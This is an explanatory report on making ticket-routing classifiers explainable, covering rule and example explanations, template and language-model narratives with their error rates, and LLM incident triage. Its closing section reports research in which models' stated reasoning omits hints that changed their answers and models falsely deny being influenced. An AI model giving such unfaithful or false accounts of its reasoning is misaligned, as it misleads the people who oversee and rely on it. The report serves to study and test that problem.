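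precision(rule) = share of varied texts containing the rule's words that get the same category ≥ 0.95

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates at each step. If several rules reach 95%, it selects the one that applies to the most texts, which is called having the greatest coverage.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the published software in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to keep each word outside the rule. If the invented ticket keeps "mobile", the other four words can produce 16 versions. Twelve of them, or 75%, go to Mobile, and the four that go to Loans contain "loan" but not "screen". Keeping "screen" instead also gives 75%. If both words stay, all eight possible versions go to Mobile, so the rule is "mobile" with "screen".

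The team might read this as "every ticket with 'mobile' and 'screen' comes to us", which is false. "Loan payment error on mobile loan screen" contains both words and goes to Loans. The program never tested that text because it only removed words. Coverage is also low, since only one past ticket in a hundred contains "mobile" and the rule can apply to at most that many.

For linear classifiers on tf-idf values, Lopardo and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the method picks words in descending order of weight times idf and stops when the outcome is certain enough. On the invented ticket, the rule consists of the top two words in the contrast between Mobile and Loans. The proof relies on an approximation that improves with the number of different words, though it also worked well on short texts.

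The published software follows this order less closely when the classifier is confident, because many rules then pass the test and the software picks among them roughly at random. On film reviews, the overlap between its rules and the predicted words averaged 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match, and rose to 0.59 when the classifier was less than 75% confident. Two runs on an easy ticket could therefore give the team two different but correct rules.

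A rule can also leave out a word the classifier needs if that word is repeated. Lopardo and colleagues built a classifier that rates a review as positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". When "very" occurred five times, the software usually left it out of the rule. Each occurrence has a 50% chance of being dropped in a test, so all five are dropped in only 1 in 32 tests, or about 3%, which is within the permitted 5% of failures.

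Cases near the border between two categories can need very long rules. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man who, according to a classifier, has a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. His rule lists nine of his twelve recorded attributes, so it does little more than describe him. Misassigned tickets are probably often close calls too, so the method may work worst on the tickets that teams ask about.

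Readers seem to apply rules more accurately than weights. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, 26 students tried to predict what a model would do with new cases and could answer "I don't know". After seeing one rule, they were right in 93–100% of the predictions they made, depending on the task. After one LIME explanation, the range was 58–98%. On the income task, they took 13 seconds per prediction with a rule and 29 with LIME. They attempted only 43% of the cases with a rule, compared with 89% with LIME, because they correctly noticed that the rule didn't cover the rest. All the students had taken or were taking a machine-learning course, so help-desk clerks might do worse.

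### A similar ticket from the past

Examples need no technical vocabulary, and *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) notes that researchers consider them particularly suitable for lay people. The difficulty is choosing one. Suppose the invented archive contains "mobile screen frozen", which Mobile resolved, and "loan payment rejected at branch", which Loans resolved. Each shares two words with the new ticket.

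An engineer would choose the loan ticket, because it describes the same kind of fault. For the classifier, the frozen-screen ticket is a slightly closer match, because "mobile" and "screen" together outweigh "loan" and "payment". Showing the loan ticket would help to correct the error, but only the frozen-screen ticket would help to explain why the classifier chose Mobile. A box labelled "similar tickets" leaves the reader to guess which kind of similarity is meant.

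The number of examples can mislead too. In an IBM demonstration, a loan officer compares a customer called Robert with three earlier customers, all of whom defaulted. Their similarity to Robert is 0.69, 0.11 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without those figures, the officer might count all three as precedents, though only the first is much like Robert.

Influence functions choose past cases by their effect on the classifier. The direct way to measure this would be to retrain the model without each past case in turn, which takes far too long. Influence functions estimate how the error on a new case x would change if a past case z counted slightly more in training:

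influence(z on x) = −gradient(x) × H⁻¹ × gradient(z)

Each gradient shows how the error on one case responds to changes in the model's weights. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the error across all the training cases rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A past case is influential if training on it shifts the weights in a direction that affects the error on the new case, especially if few other training cases counteract that shift.

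An insurer in Bhatt and colleagues' study wanted to use this method to show drivers how it had priced similar drivers, but the calculation took too long for customers to wait. When the insurer let it finish, many of the influential drivers were outliers, and the same ones were influential for every customer. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) explains why. Influence depends both on how similarly the model treats two cases and on how representative they are, so an outlier can affect a wide range of predictions.

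Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, found that the most influential examples were often outliers or had the wrong label. They instead ranked past cases by their influence on one prediction relative to their effect on the whole model, which returned more intuitive examples. That is better for a reader at Mobile, but the maintainers may prefer the original list because they can correct past tickets that have the wrong team's name on them.

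### "Reasonable" explanations of wrong decisions

In *AI Explainability 360* (2022), Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM Research, who had built a free toolkit of explanation methods, describe a case much like ticket routing. The IT division of a large corporation used a classifier to sort customer complaints into a few hundred categories. The classifier was close to 95% accurate, but people distrusted it because nobody could explain its errors.

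The team turned to a method from *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The paper calls the method contrastive, although it does not subtract one category's scores from another's. It looks for the smallest part of the input that would get the same category on its own, and for something absent that would have changed the category if present. Doctors reason this way when they diagnose flu because a patient has a cough and fever but no chills.

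In the invented ticket, "mobile" is enough on its own, with 1.0 for Mobile and −0.6 for Loans. The absent part could be any word that favours Loans by more than 0.2, perhaps "interest". The explanation would be that the ticket went to Mobile because it contains "mobile" and lacks "interest". This claim is weaker than an anchor, because "mobile" alone is enough only if no other words change the result.

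To find the absent part, the method searches for an addition δ that minimises four terms:

c × (lead of the original category) + β × sum of |δ| + sum of δ² + γ × (rebuilding error)²

The first term falls as another category's score approaches that of the original category. The next two terms keep the addition small. The last term penalizes unrealistic inputs, using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds realistic inputs well but rebuilds unrealistic ones badly. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

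Experts at the corporation judged about 80% of these explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method that resembled LIME. Arya and colleagues say the experts gained a better intuition for why the system made a mistake, and that in most cases the explanation showed that the mistake was acceptable.

That last remark suggests that "reasonable" partly measured how excusable the error looked. If a classifier sent complaints to the wrong category because of the clerk's signature, a faithful explanation would look absurd, and the experts ought to call it unreasonable. A method that left out the signature could get a better rating. The comparison also comes from the method's developers and their colleagues, who don't say how many explanations or experts there were, or whether the experts knew which method produced each explanation.

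The improvement may still be real. Some complaints are misclassified because their writers left something out, which a list of the words present can't show. But the 80% shows that the explanations were plausible, not that they were faithful or helped anyone find the right category.

### The second-ranked team's reasons

Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that someone who asks why an input got its category mainly wants the evidence for that category, and that the evidence against it is secondary. This seems right for correct decisions, but when a decision is wrong, the evidence against the category may be the most useful part of the explanation, as it was for the misassigned IsBank ticket that contained "telegram".

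When Aktas and Yilmaz asked staff to judge IssueTAG's assignments together with LIME's explanations, this was the only assignment anyone rated untrustworthy. The participant who gave that rating objected that such an important word should have counted for the assignment, not against it.

She was right that the word was important, but a positive weight would only have counted as more support for the wrong team. The word already supported the right team, which the classifier had ranked second. Aktas and Yilmaz conclude that she could have chosen the right team if she had seen the explanations for both.

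A contrast would have shown in one line that "telegram" favoured the second team over the first. For IssueTAG's linear classifier, the program should subtract the words' contributions directly, because two separate six-word LIME lists may not contain the same words. This is only one ticket, but it gives a company a reason to consider offering a second team in the interface.

### Which form suits which request

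Data scientists at a bank who worked with Arya and colleagues used LIME or SHAP to find out what drove a decision, the contrastive method to find a small change that would alter it, and similar cases to check whether similar inputs got the same decision. The five requests behind a complaint about a ticket need a slightly different list of questions and methods.

| Request | Suitable form | What to check before showing it |
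|---|---|---|
| What drove the decision? | A rule, or the words with the largest contributions | Whether the rule still holds when the ticket contains additional words |
| Why us and not them? | A contrast between two teams | Whether the other team is the one the reader has in mind |
| What would have changed it? | A counterfactual | Whether a clerk could and should write the changed ticket |
| Is it an error? | A similar resolved ticket, for someone who knows the products | Whether the tickets share a fault or only some words |
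| Who will fix it? | None of these; the reader needs a name and a procedure | Whether that person can reroute the ticket or correct the classifier |

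## Turning computed reasons into sentences

Whichever form of explanation a company chooses, its software produces words and numbers, but a clerk or team lead needs sentences. A narrative is a set of computed reasons written as ordinary sentences. People can write fixed sentences with gaps for a program to fill, or a language model can write new text for each case.

### Why a list of inputs fails business readers

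At LinkedIn, a model with over 100 inputs predicted which customers would buy more job slots, the spaces in which companies advertise vacancies. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) shows that if LinkedIn had passed on LIME's output unchanged, sales staff would have received a score of 0.85 followed by entries such as "paid_job_s4: 0.030" and "job_view_s4: 0.013".

Only the model's owners know that "s4" means last month and "s3" the month before. Clearer names would help, but the list also separates inputs that belong together. It shows views of a customer's adverts last month and the month before as two inputs, when a salesperson wants to know whether views went up. It also lists views and viewers separately, although they give the reader much the same information. Other inputs help the model to predict but would mean nothing to a salesperson under any name.

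*Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (Zytek, 2025) describes similar difficulties in work with child welfare screeners and presents software that explains predictions using inputs people can interpret.

A ticket classifier's inputs are familiar words, which helps, but a ticket containing "mobile", "screen", "app" and "phone" would still produce four reasons where a team lead would see one. A fragment of an error code might strongly influence the decision but mean nothing to the reader. Leaving it out makes the explanation easier to read but can hide a fault in the classifier, so the maintainers should keep the complete list.

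### How CrystalCandle builds its sentences

CrystalCandle is LinkedIn's program for turning contributions from LIME, SHAP and similar methods into narratives. The model's owners first prepare a file that describes every input and a set of sentence templates. The program then works through five steps:

1. It groups the inputs that belong in one sentence. Views last month and views the month before become "views per job".
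2. It scores each group by the largest importance of any input in it.
3. It compares groups that would tell the reader nearly the same thing and keeps only the highest-scoring one.
4. It fills in the template for each remaining group, such as "{name} changed from {old value} to {new value}".
5. If the owners want paragraphs, it joins sentences on the same theme with words like "and" or "moreover".

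Yang and colleagues give this example for one customer:

| Sentence | Importance of its inputs | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views per job changed | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.6 | Shown first |
| Purchased 30 job slots | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.4 | Shown second |
| Viewers per job changed | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 | Dropped, because it overlaps with views |

If the program ranks each group by its largest importance, a group of many weak inputs ranks below a group with one strong input, even if the weak inputs add up to more. For a linear ticket classifier, the program could add the contributions instead, which gives 1.8 for "mobile" and "screen" together.

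The finished sentence might be "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month." It describes the customer, and the reader has to infer that the change raised the score. In this example, last month's views have most of the importance, so the model may have responded more to the high level than to the increase. The owners can also set a threshold, such as showing the sentence only if views rose by more than 10%. The explanation for a customer with high but steady views would then omit the most important reason.

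Owners can rank a sentence lower if they think it won't interest the reader. They can also add facts the model never received, such as the website a customer visited most. Fixed templates can therefore be unfaithful to the model too, although people chose these departures and can look them up.

The program's first version only grouped inputs and filled in templates. LinkedIn made it remove duplicates and join sentences after users asked for this. Sales staff also found some of the wording confusing. The early sentence "Distinct countries of job posts changed value" could have referred to where the viewers lived or to where the employers were recruiting. The data scientists reviewed the sentences with sales staff in several working sessions and rewrote the unclear ones. Over 80% of the job-slot templates later worked for a second product, which cut its preparation time by more than half.

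### What the sales figures measure

By the end of 2020, more than 5,000 sales representatives had access to recommendations with these narratives. Ten of them answered a survey and gave the recommendations an average of 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness, where the top mark meant that the recommendations had become indispensable to their work. Ten replies are too few to draw strong conclusions about 5,000 people, and the ratings covered the whole recommendation, including the prediction, rather than the narrative alone.

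LinkedIn later used CrystalCandle in Account Prioritizer, a tool that ranks existing customers by how much their spending is likely to grow or shrink. *Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) reports that sales staff in a focus group did not find scores alone very helpful. They wanted the reasons so they could check them against what they knew about the customer. In the finished tool, the reasons appear when a representative points at an icon next to the score.

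The company ran several comparisons:

| What sales staff saw | What LinkedIn compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with narratives, learning products | Alerts from handwritten rules | Staff clicked on 5.9% of alerts, against 2.4% |
| Predictions with narratives, hiring products | Alerts from handwritten rules | 2.3%, against 1.7% |
| Predictions with narratives, job slots | No alerts | 17.0% of sales opportunities succeeded, against 14.0% (p = 0.084) |
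| Predictions with narratives, recruiter licences | No alerts | 9.6%, against 5.9% (p = 0.214) |
| Account Prioritizer scores with narratives | No scores | Renewal sales relative to target were 8.08% higher |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Neither success rate meets that standard. Average spending per account in the job-slot test was twice as high with alerts, $65,733 against $32,626, but the p-value was 0.074. That p-value is hard to reconcile with the standard errors of about $4,700 and $4,500 that Yang and colleagues report beside the averages.

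The Account Prioritizer test was larger, with about 4,500 customers in each of two groups. For six months, each representative saw scores for a random half of their customers. The result covers only representatives who opened the tool at least once. Because their working hours were limited, they may also have shifted time from customers without scores to customers with them. The gap between the groups would then overstate how much extra money the tool brought in overall.

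None of these tests separates the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions, because LinkedIn had no group that saw the scores without the reasons. The focus group makes it plausible that the reasons encouraged people to use the tool, but in the one comment from sales staff that Jena and colleagues quote, the praise is for "the predictive models" and the time they saved.

### Narratives written by a language model

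In 2021, Yang and colleagues chose templates partly because training a program to write freely would have required many example explanations, and sales staff rarely wrote down how they reached a decision. Large language models can write a narrative without those examples, from a table of contributions and a few instructions.

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story!*, tested this with a method they call XAIstories. They gave GPT-4 a description of the data, the prediction and the SHAP values, and asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences. The predictions came from random forests and concerned football awards, school results and creditworthiness.

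Over 90% of the general readers in one survey found the narratives convincing, but they never saw the SHAP values behind them and so could not compare the two. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the survey as evidence that narratives are more convincing than SHAP values. In that paper's own experiment, with 320 people, narratives made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often without improving their decisions.

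In another survey, Martens and colleagues compared narratives directly with SHAP charts. People played a bank employee and answered questions about credit decisions, and they were correct significantly more often with a narrative than with a chart. In a third survey, 82 people tried to explain why a program had misclassified a picture and then read GPT-4's version, which used a counterfactual explanation. In more than 75% of cases, they found GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own.

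"Convincing" is a measure of plausibility, which GPT-4's instructions had asked for, and not of faithfulness.

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, added a check on the text. Explingo has two parts, both built on GPT-4o. The narrator receives each input's name, value and contribution, together with a few sample narratives in the style the company wants. The grader compares the finished text with the contributions and awards up to four points on each of four measures:

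- accuracy, or whether everything in the text is correct
- completeness, or whether all the inputs appear with their values and directions
- fluency, or how closely the style matches the samples
- conciseness, which a formula calculates from the number of words per input

If the total is too low, the system can show the reader a chart instead.

Zytek and colleagues produced 2,197 narratives about house prices, school results, poisonous mushrooms and malicious PDF files. Without sample narratives, GPT-4o scored 4.0 out of 4 for both accuracy and completeness but 0.9 for conciseness. Giving it five handwritten samples raised conciseness to 3.7 but lowered accuracy to 3.1. The best total, 15.0 out of 16, came from combining one handwritten sample with three that the system itself had generated and graded.

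These marks depend on how reliable the grader is. It agreed with people on 96% of 50 test narratives, for both accuracy and completeness, but Zytek and colleagues had used the same 50 to adjust its instructions until agreement was high enough. On other material it made clear mistakes, such as marking a correct narrative about a poisonous mushroom as inaccurate. It also gave one set of PDF narratives zero for accuracy, probably because they used phrases such as "the larger file size" and the grader was not given the usual size. Grader error may therefore explain part of the fall in accuracy.

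### What goes wrong in generated narratives

The most detailed evidence on errors comes from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, November 2026). In this study, five language models explained 400 unfavourable decisions that random forests had made about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school applications. Each language model received a profile of the person and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values.

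| Language model | Correct signs | Correct ranks | Correct values | Main reasons included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% | 94.3% |

A wrong sign turns a reason against the decision into a reason for it, or the reverse. In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a "plausible falsehood". In the employment data, for example, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment, which most readers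 would accept.

Some narratives changed the facts, as when GPT-4o mini wrote to employees who had received job offers from other companies that they "have had limited external offers". Others invented a cause. For a third of the students, all three main inputs pointed towards passing, so none of them supported the decision to send the students to remedial classes. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large explained the decision by describing strengths as risks, and even referred to past difficulties for students who had never failed a class.

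Omissions were rarer and mostly came from the two small models, which left out between 5% and 9% of the main reasons on the loan data. A narrative that leaves out a main reason can still be correct in every statement it contains.

The narratives also mentioned personal attributes that the classifiers had not used. In some runs, the profile included attributes such as sex, age, race or health, with a note that they had played no part in the prediction. Health still appeared in 28% of GPT-4o mini's narratives for students in poor health, compared with 2% for the rest. Nearly half of these mentions described health as affecting the outcome.

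Claude Sonnet 4.6's narratives had a subtler problem. Those for 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, included a statement that attributes such as race had not influenced the decision. The statement was true, but the narratives were limited to 250 words, and those that included it covered 10.7% of the less important inputs, compared with 23.6% for those without it.

Removing the attributes from the profile stopped nearly all the mentions but not the sign errors. A help desk should therefore not give the language model the customer's name or other details that the classifier did not use. Van den Bulck and colleagues expect newer models to make fewer factual errors, which fits the gap between the large and small models in their test. They are less optimistic about differences in what narratives mention and in their tone, which also occurred with the most accurate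 models.

### One ticket written three ways

The contributions to Mobile's score for "loan payment error on mobile screen" make this raw list:

> mobile +1.2, screen +0.6, loan −0.5, payment +0.1, error 0

A template could name the two words that helped the chosen team most and the one that counted most against it:

> This ticket went to Mobile mainly because it contains "mobile" and "screen". The word "loan" counted against Mobile.

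A language model might write this:

> The ticket went to Mobile mainly because it contains the word "mobile", which customers often use when the app fails. The second reason was "screen", which appears once. The third was "loan", which also pointed to Mobile because many customers now repay their loans in the app.

The last sentence is wrong, because "loan" took 0.5 off Mobile's score. The error is easy to miss, since people normally repay loans in apps. It is also especially harmful here, because an engineer who read the template might notice that "loan" pointed away from Mobile and try the Loans team, whereas the generated text presents the word as a reason to keep the ticket.

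### Checking a narrative against the contributions

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) proposes a check that would catch this error. A second language model reads the narrative and extracts the rank and sign of each reason, along with any input value the text gives. An ordinary program then compares these with the original ranks, signs and values. In a ticket, the value of a word can be the number of times it occurs.

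| Word | Rank: narrative / computed | Sign: narrative / computed | Occurrences: narrative / ticket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mobile | 1 / 1 | + / + | none given / 1 | Correct |
| screen | 2 / 2 | + / + | 1 / 1 | Correct |
| loan | 3 / 3 | + / − | none given / 1 | Wrong sign |

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues calculate a separate accuracy for ranks, signs and values:

accuracy = number of recorded items that match / number of recorded items

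In this example, the narrative matches on 3 of 3 ranks, 2 of 3 signs and 1 of 1 values. That is six of seven items, or 86%, but the wrong sign still leads the engineer in the wrong direction. A company should therefore reject any text with a mismatch instead of setting a pass mark.

The check does not catch omissions. If the language model had left out the sentence about "loan", every remaining item would have matched and the narrative would have passed. So the program also needs a list of words that must appear, such as the three with the largest contributions.

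It cannot judge the claim that customers often write "mobile" when the app fails, because the contributions contain no information about customers' habits. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions and asked for them in their instructions. They tried to identify unreasonable ones by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy", but the results were uninformative when other researchers tried the method on complete narratives. For a ticket, it is easier to tell the language model not to add background.

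The check also takes the contributions as correct. If LIME got a word's sign wrong, a narrative that repeated the error would pass.

### Several agents drafting and checking

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) makes this check part of the writing process. It divides the work among agents, language models with one task each. A narrator writes the text, and an evaluator extracts the ranks, signs and values from it. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table, and the narrator revises the text if they differ.

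He and Martens tested the system on 100 cases from five datasets, with four inputs per narrative. The language models were Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GPT-5, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five started from the same drafts, which an older DeepSeek model had written. He and Martens chose the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement.

The basic system did best with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the number of narratives the evaluator marked unfaithful fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after a second. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 14 were still marked unfaithful after two revisions, because the evaluator reported only that a value or rank was wrong and the narrator often failed to produce the correct one. Adding a critic that supplied the correction reduced the 14 to 5. Most of the models gained little from further rounds.

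Another agent, meant to make the text flow better, undid much of the improvement. With this agent, 28 of Claude's 100 narratives and 47 of Mistral's were unfaithful after two revisions. It sometimes suggested grouping similar reasons, which changed their order, or reversing an effect to match common sense. In one student's case, a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but an early draft had already changed this to the opposite. Companies that ask a language model to polish an explanation should run the check again after polishing.

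Some of the remaining errors were false alarms. When a narrative described one effect as "slight" and another as "minor", the evaluator could not reliably tell which ranked higher. Claude's narrator sometimes solved this by writing "the second most impactful factor", which is clumsier but unambiguous. Letting all five models vote on the extraction reduced Claude's unfaithful narratives from 3 to 1, but raised the number for DeepSeek with a critic from 5 to 9, because weaker models could outvote a better one.

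He and Martens examined the narratives the evaluator rejected but not all the ones it accepted, so a few errors may have gone unnoticed. They relied on earlier work by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, whose extraction model raised false alarms but missed no errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a different model, checked 100 of its extractions by hand, and found 94 completely correct.

### Choosing between templates and generated text

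Explingo cost 0.38 US cents per narrative, including grading, so explaining IsBank's 380 tickets a day would cost about $1.44. Repeated checks and revisions would add to this, but price would hardly affect the choice between generated text and templates. Templates cost almost nothing to run but take more work to prepare. At LinkedIn, people grouped the inputs, wrote the sentences and translated them into code by hand. A ticket classifier needs much less preparation, because its inputs are words that need no separate labels, and one template can serve thousands of them. Only grouping related words, such as "app" and "mobile", would still require someone who knows the products.

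Templates are also more consistent, since the same contributions always produce the same sentence. Language models can give different answers to the same request even at the setting meant to prevent this, as He and Martens found with their evaluator. If Mobile and Loans open a disputed ticket and read different reasons, they will argue about the reasons as well as the classification. A company that uses generated text should save the first approved version and show that to everyone.

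Templates only cover cases that somebody has foreseen. If a close ticket goes to a team because of that team's higher starting value, the template for the invented ticket would still name two words and give the wrong impression. Somebody has to write another sentence for this case, such as "The words in this ticket did not clearly point to any team, and Mobile receives the most tickets." A language model can describe unusual combinations without a sentence written in advance. But two of the models began to make up reasons when describing one such combination, the students whose main inputs all pointed towards passing.

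A faulty template produces the same error in every ticket, so people are likely to notice it, and correcting one line fixes them all. Errors in generated text appear in only some tickets and vary between them. If 3 in 100 explanations contained an error, IsBank's teams would receive about 11 faulty ones a day. Using an outside provider's large language model may also mean sending customers' details to another company. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that an organisation can avoid this by running a small model on its own computers, but the small models in their study made the most errors.

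Templates are the better choice for explaining ticket routing. The explanation needs only two or three short sentences, and a language model can add little except background that nobody can check. Generated text is more useful when a case has dozens of different inputs, as a loan application does, provided that the company checks every narrative and substitutes a template for any that fail. If a help desk finds its templates too stiff, it can have a language model suggest better wording once and have people review it before it is used in any ticket.

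## When a language model makes the decision and states its own reasons

A language model can also choose which team gets the ticket. It receives the ticket and a description of each team, then outputs a team name and a written reason. The receiving team can read this reason without anyone having to translate a table of contributions. But without that table, nobody can check the reason against the calculation behind the decision.

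### From prompt to label

The company writes a prompt, which is the text the model receives as input. For the invented ticket, it could have four parts:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Choose the team that should resolve this ticket. |
| Teams | Mobile maintains the app. Loans maintains the systems that calculate and collect repayments. |
| Ticket | loan payment error on mobile screen |
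| Output | One sentence giving the reason, a quotation from the ticket, and one team name from the list |

The model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given the prompt and the output so far. An ordinary program then reads the team name and forwards the ticket. The program should reject names not on the list, because a language model can produce the name of a team that doesn't exist.

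This set-up doesn't need past tickets. If the Loans team takes over insurance claims on Monday, someone adds a line to the team's description, whereas a trained classifier would need labelled examples first.

Some systems produce only the label. In *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, Kiashemshaki, Khosravani and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on old tickets from two large software projects, Eclipse and Mozilla, to name the developer who should fix each fault. The model's first choice was right for 15.6% of the Eclipse tickets and 1.3% of the Mozilla tickets. When it could list ten names, the list included the right one for 47.5% of the Eclipse tickets and 75.3% of the Mozilla tickets. Picking one person from many years of contributors is far harder than picking one of IsBank's 62 teams, but a language model needs the same accuracy test as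 any other classifier.

Other systems require a reason in a fixed form. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one that sorts security alerts by whether they need action. Each report must contain a verdict, a brief rationale based on evidence the system has fetched, and details such as the user and machine involved. The system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) must also cite the recorded evidence that supports its verdict and give its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. A search that finds nothing does not by itself count as evidence that an alert is harmless. A help desk needs a similar rule, since a ticket that never mentions the app may still belong to Mobile.

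### COMET at Microsoft

Microsoft's cloud services generate incident reports about outages and malfunctions, often with long machine logs. *Large Language Models Can Provide Accurate and Interpretable Incident Triage* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents COMET, a system that assigns these incidents to teams. COMET removes log entries that aren't critical, and a language model then extracts keywords using background knowledge about the services. According to Zhao and colleagues, COMET next retrieves similar past incidents, and a language model uses the results to choose a team.

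COMET ran on several Microsoft services for more than six months. The paper's abstract reports higher accuracy and a shorter time to mitigation (the time until a fault stops causing harm), but gives no figure for either. Zhao and colleagues call the system's incident summaries "interpretable", but the abstract doesn't define the word. The system builds these summaries from a decision tree of engineers' past experience and passes them to the language model.

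"Interpretable" seems to mean that an engineer can read the material the model worked from. This is useful because a log entry that the filter removed cannot have influenced the model's choice. But a list of twenty keywords doesn't show which of them led to the assignment.

### Newer systems

In the Triangle system, which Microsoft has used since mid-2024, each participating team has its own agent. Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle system* explains that the agent uses past incidents and the team's troubleshooting guides to accept or reject each incoming incident. When it accepts one, it gives its reasoning to the engineer who reviews the incident. By January 2025, six teams were using agents. The agents were 90% accurate, and one team's time to mitigation had fallen by 38%.

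Yu, Fang and colleagues, in *Triangle* (2025), describe a larger version in which the agents negotiate:

1. A language model rewrites the incident in the vocabulary of the teams' own documents and extracts key phrases about the location, the symptoms and the skills needed.
2. The system shortlists teams that resolved similar incidents, using tf-idf, and teams whose documents match.
3. Each shortlisted team's agent searches that team's monitoring logs and shares a summary.
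4. The agents vote. A team with more than half the votes gets the incident, and otherwise the system draws up a new shortlist, for up to five rounds.

Across six services, the first assignment was right for 64–97% of incidents. The service with the lowest accuracy had automatically generated descriptions with little context. The time until the right team started work fell by 18–91%. This compares the three months before launch with the three months after, so other changes may have contributed.

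In a separate test on past incidents, 54.7% reached the right team at the first attempt and 91.7% within five attempts. Without the log summaries, the share within five attempts fell to 65.8%, so the summaries must have affected many assignments. But this result is for the system as a whole, so it can't show whether the reason given for a particular incident names the log entry that affected its assignment.

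Voting also makes a single decision harder to explain. If three of five agents vote for Loans, each may have a different reason, and the text from one agent explains at most one vote. A faithful explanation would have to include the vote count.

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Triage*, designed their system around its justifications. They break past solutions into reusable reasoning steps, called triage rules, because a new incident may share some steps with an old one even if no old incident matches it entirely. Teams that receive an incident use the justification to learn its context. The system has run in Microsoft's cloud for more than six months. They report an accuracy "10 percentage higher", presumably meaning percentage points, but don't specify the comparison in the abstract.

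All these accuracy figures measure whether incidents reached the right team. A system could score 97% and still give unfaithful reasons for every assignment.

### Reason first or label first

A language model generates text from beginning to end, so if the prompt asks for the label first, the reason cannot have influenced the label. Once the model has written "Mobile", it will tend to produce a reason that fits. The maintainers can see this by replacing the label with "Loans" and letting the model continue. It will probably produce an equally fluent reason, such as "The ticket reports a failed loan payment."

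A reason written after the label can still be accurate, because the same words in the ticket may have shaped both. A reason written before the label can also affect it, because the model calculates the label from all the preceding text. This is a good argument for asking for the reason first, but the reason may still have no effect. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models' internal activity which found that some models settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning, which the researchers called "Reasoning Theater".

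Altering a model's stated reasoning is one way to test whether its answer depends on that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, it probably did not depend on the reasoning. For the invented ticket, the maintainers could replace the model's reason with "The fault is in collecting a loan payment" and let the model continue to the label. If the label is still Mobile, the reason had little influence.

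Reasoning models generate a long working text before the visible answer. Even when the visible answer starts with the label, some reasoning has come before it, and the short reason the team reads is separate from that working text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* sets out to test whether models that follow a misleading hint mention it more often in the working text than in the answer. A company with access to both texts should store both.

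### Experiments on stated reasons

Researchers usually test a model's stated reasons by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, they know the addition influenced it and can check whether the explanation mentions the addition.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. In one version, the prompt contained solved multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. They reported that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. *Lie to Me* reports that the explanations never mentioned the features that had influenced the answers. A help desk could create the same problem by accident. If all six sample tickets in its prompt belong to Mobile, the model may favour Mobile for the next ticket and cite the word "mobile" as the reason.

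In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by inserting hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that it did in as few as 25% of these cases.

Asking the model directly does not solve this problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although a hint had demonstrably affected their answers. A team lead who asks the model whether the clerk's signature influenced an assignment may likewise get a confident but false denial.

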